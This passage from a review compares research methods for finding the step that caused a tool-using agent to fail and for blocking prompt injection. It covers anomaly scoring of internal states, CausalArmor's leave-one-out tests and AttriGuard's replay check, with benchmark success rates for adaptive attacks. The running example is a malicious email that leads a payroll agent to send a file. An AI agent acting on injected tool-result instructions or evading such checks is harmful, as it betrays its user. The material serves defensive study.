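In *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026) score steps without testing the transcript. They collected 103 successful runs by a tool-using agent and trained a small network on most of them. The network takes a language model's internal states, averaged over each step, and learns how they normally change during a successful run. In a failed run, each step's score is the squared distance between its actual state and the one the network reconstructs, so unusual steps score highly.

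The new method scores a run in 7 to 16 milliseconds if the internal states are already available, and in about a second if a model has to compute them on two large graphics processors. GPT-5 took nearly 40 seconds to read a run. The new method was also better at identifying the faulty steps, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of about 0.43, compared with 0.18 for GPT-5.

However, two older anomaly detectors that process each step separately scored 0.41, so modelling the whole run added little by this measure. A randomly chosen faulty step received a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one only 63% of the time. On the Who&When runs, which came from other agents, the method ranked the labelled step in its top three 45% of the time.

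This approach assumes that the step responsible for a failure looks unusual and that the successful runs otherwise resemble the failed one. But an unusual step isn't necessarily a cause. If the payroll agent had never sent an attachment before, the sending step might score highest and the malicious email much lower. The scores can help a reader find suspicious parts of a long transcript, but only an experiment can show what those parts did.

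### Testing the cause before the agent acts

Time is shortest just before a tool call, while the user is waiting. CausalArmor, the leave-one-out defence by Kim and colleagues, limits the delay by testing only before risky actions and running all the tests in parallel. In AgentDojo, at most 0.62% of attacks succeeded against any of the three agents it protected. Harmless tasks took 22% to 30% longer than without the defence, and runs under attack took 43% to 96% longer.

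Running the tests in parallel reduces the waiting time but not the total work, which grows with the number of tool results. If the payroll agent took a risky action at every tenth step, running leave-one-out before each of those actions would mean reading about 70 million tokens over the whole run, even with stored calculations. Kim and colleagues note that for runs with more than 200 tool calls, the tests may not all fit in memory at once and would have to run in smaller batches.

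*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a small replay instead. Before each tool call, the agent chooses its next action again, with its earlier actions unchanged but the tool results rewritten to sound less like instructions. For example, "You should send the report" becomes "The text states that the report ...". If the agent makes exactly the same call, the call goes ahead. If it uses the same tool with different details, another model decides whether the original call fits the user's task. If it doesn't use that tool at all, AttriGuard blocks the call.

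This defence prevented every standard attack in AgentDojo on four models. It roughly doubled the number of tokens and tripled the time per task, from 11 to 32 seconds for Gemini 2.5 and from 14 to 41 for Llama 3.3. When attackers knew the defence and could try up to 200 times, they succeeded in 4 of 61 cases against Gemini and 6 of 61 against Llama.

The test adds only one agent decision per tool call, so on a long run it takes much less compute than running leave-one-out before every call. But it doesn't identify which tool result caused a suspicious call, and it has more chances to make a mistake on a long run. On travel tasks that needed up to 18 tool calls, Llama completed about 20% fewer harmless tasks with the defence, which He and colleagues attribute to differences between the original decision and its repetition. If the defence wrongly blocked just 1% of harmless calls, a run with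 200 calls would have an 87% chance of at least one wrong block.

An agent may also depend on outside information for good reasons, which is a problem for both defences. If a user asks an agent to pay Alice and the agent looks up her account number, the payment depends on the tool result but still follows the user's wishes. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Is Not Authority*, built 24 such cases and moved one necessary detail from the user's request to a tool result without changing the action. Every case then looked more like an attack according to a score reconstructed from the CausalArmor paper. With Llama as the scoring model, this harmless change moved the score by 1.18 on average, while changing the action to one the user hadn't authorised moved it by 0.53.

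AttriGuard blocked 47.1% of authorised actions and 36.3% of unauthorised ones in the same kind of test, a difference that could be due to chance. Its second check was stricter with unauthorised calls, but more of those calls skipped the check because the agent had repeated them exactly. In complete runs on 14 other tasks with conflicting instructions in the tool results, AttriGuard reduced unauthorised outcomes from 17 of 70 runs to 2 of 70.

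Ahad and colleagues' result also matters for investigations after the fact, because a harmless step can have a high influence score even when the score is accurate. If the payroll agent had sent the file to the company's real accountant at the user's request, the staff directory that supplied the address might score as highly as a malicious email. The investigator would have to check separately what the user had authorised. All of these tests used benchmark tasks, and none of the studies traced an unsafe action in a real incident.
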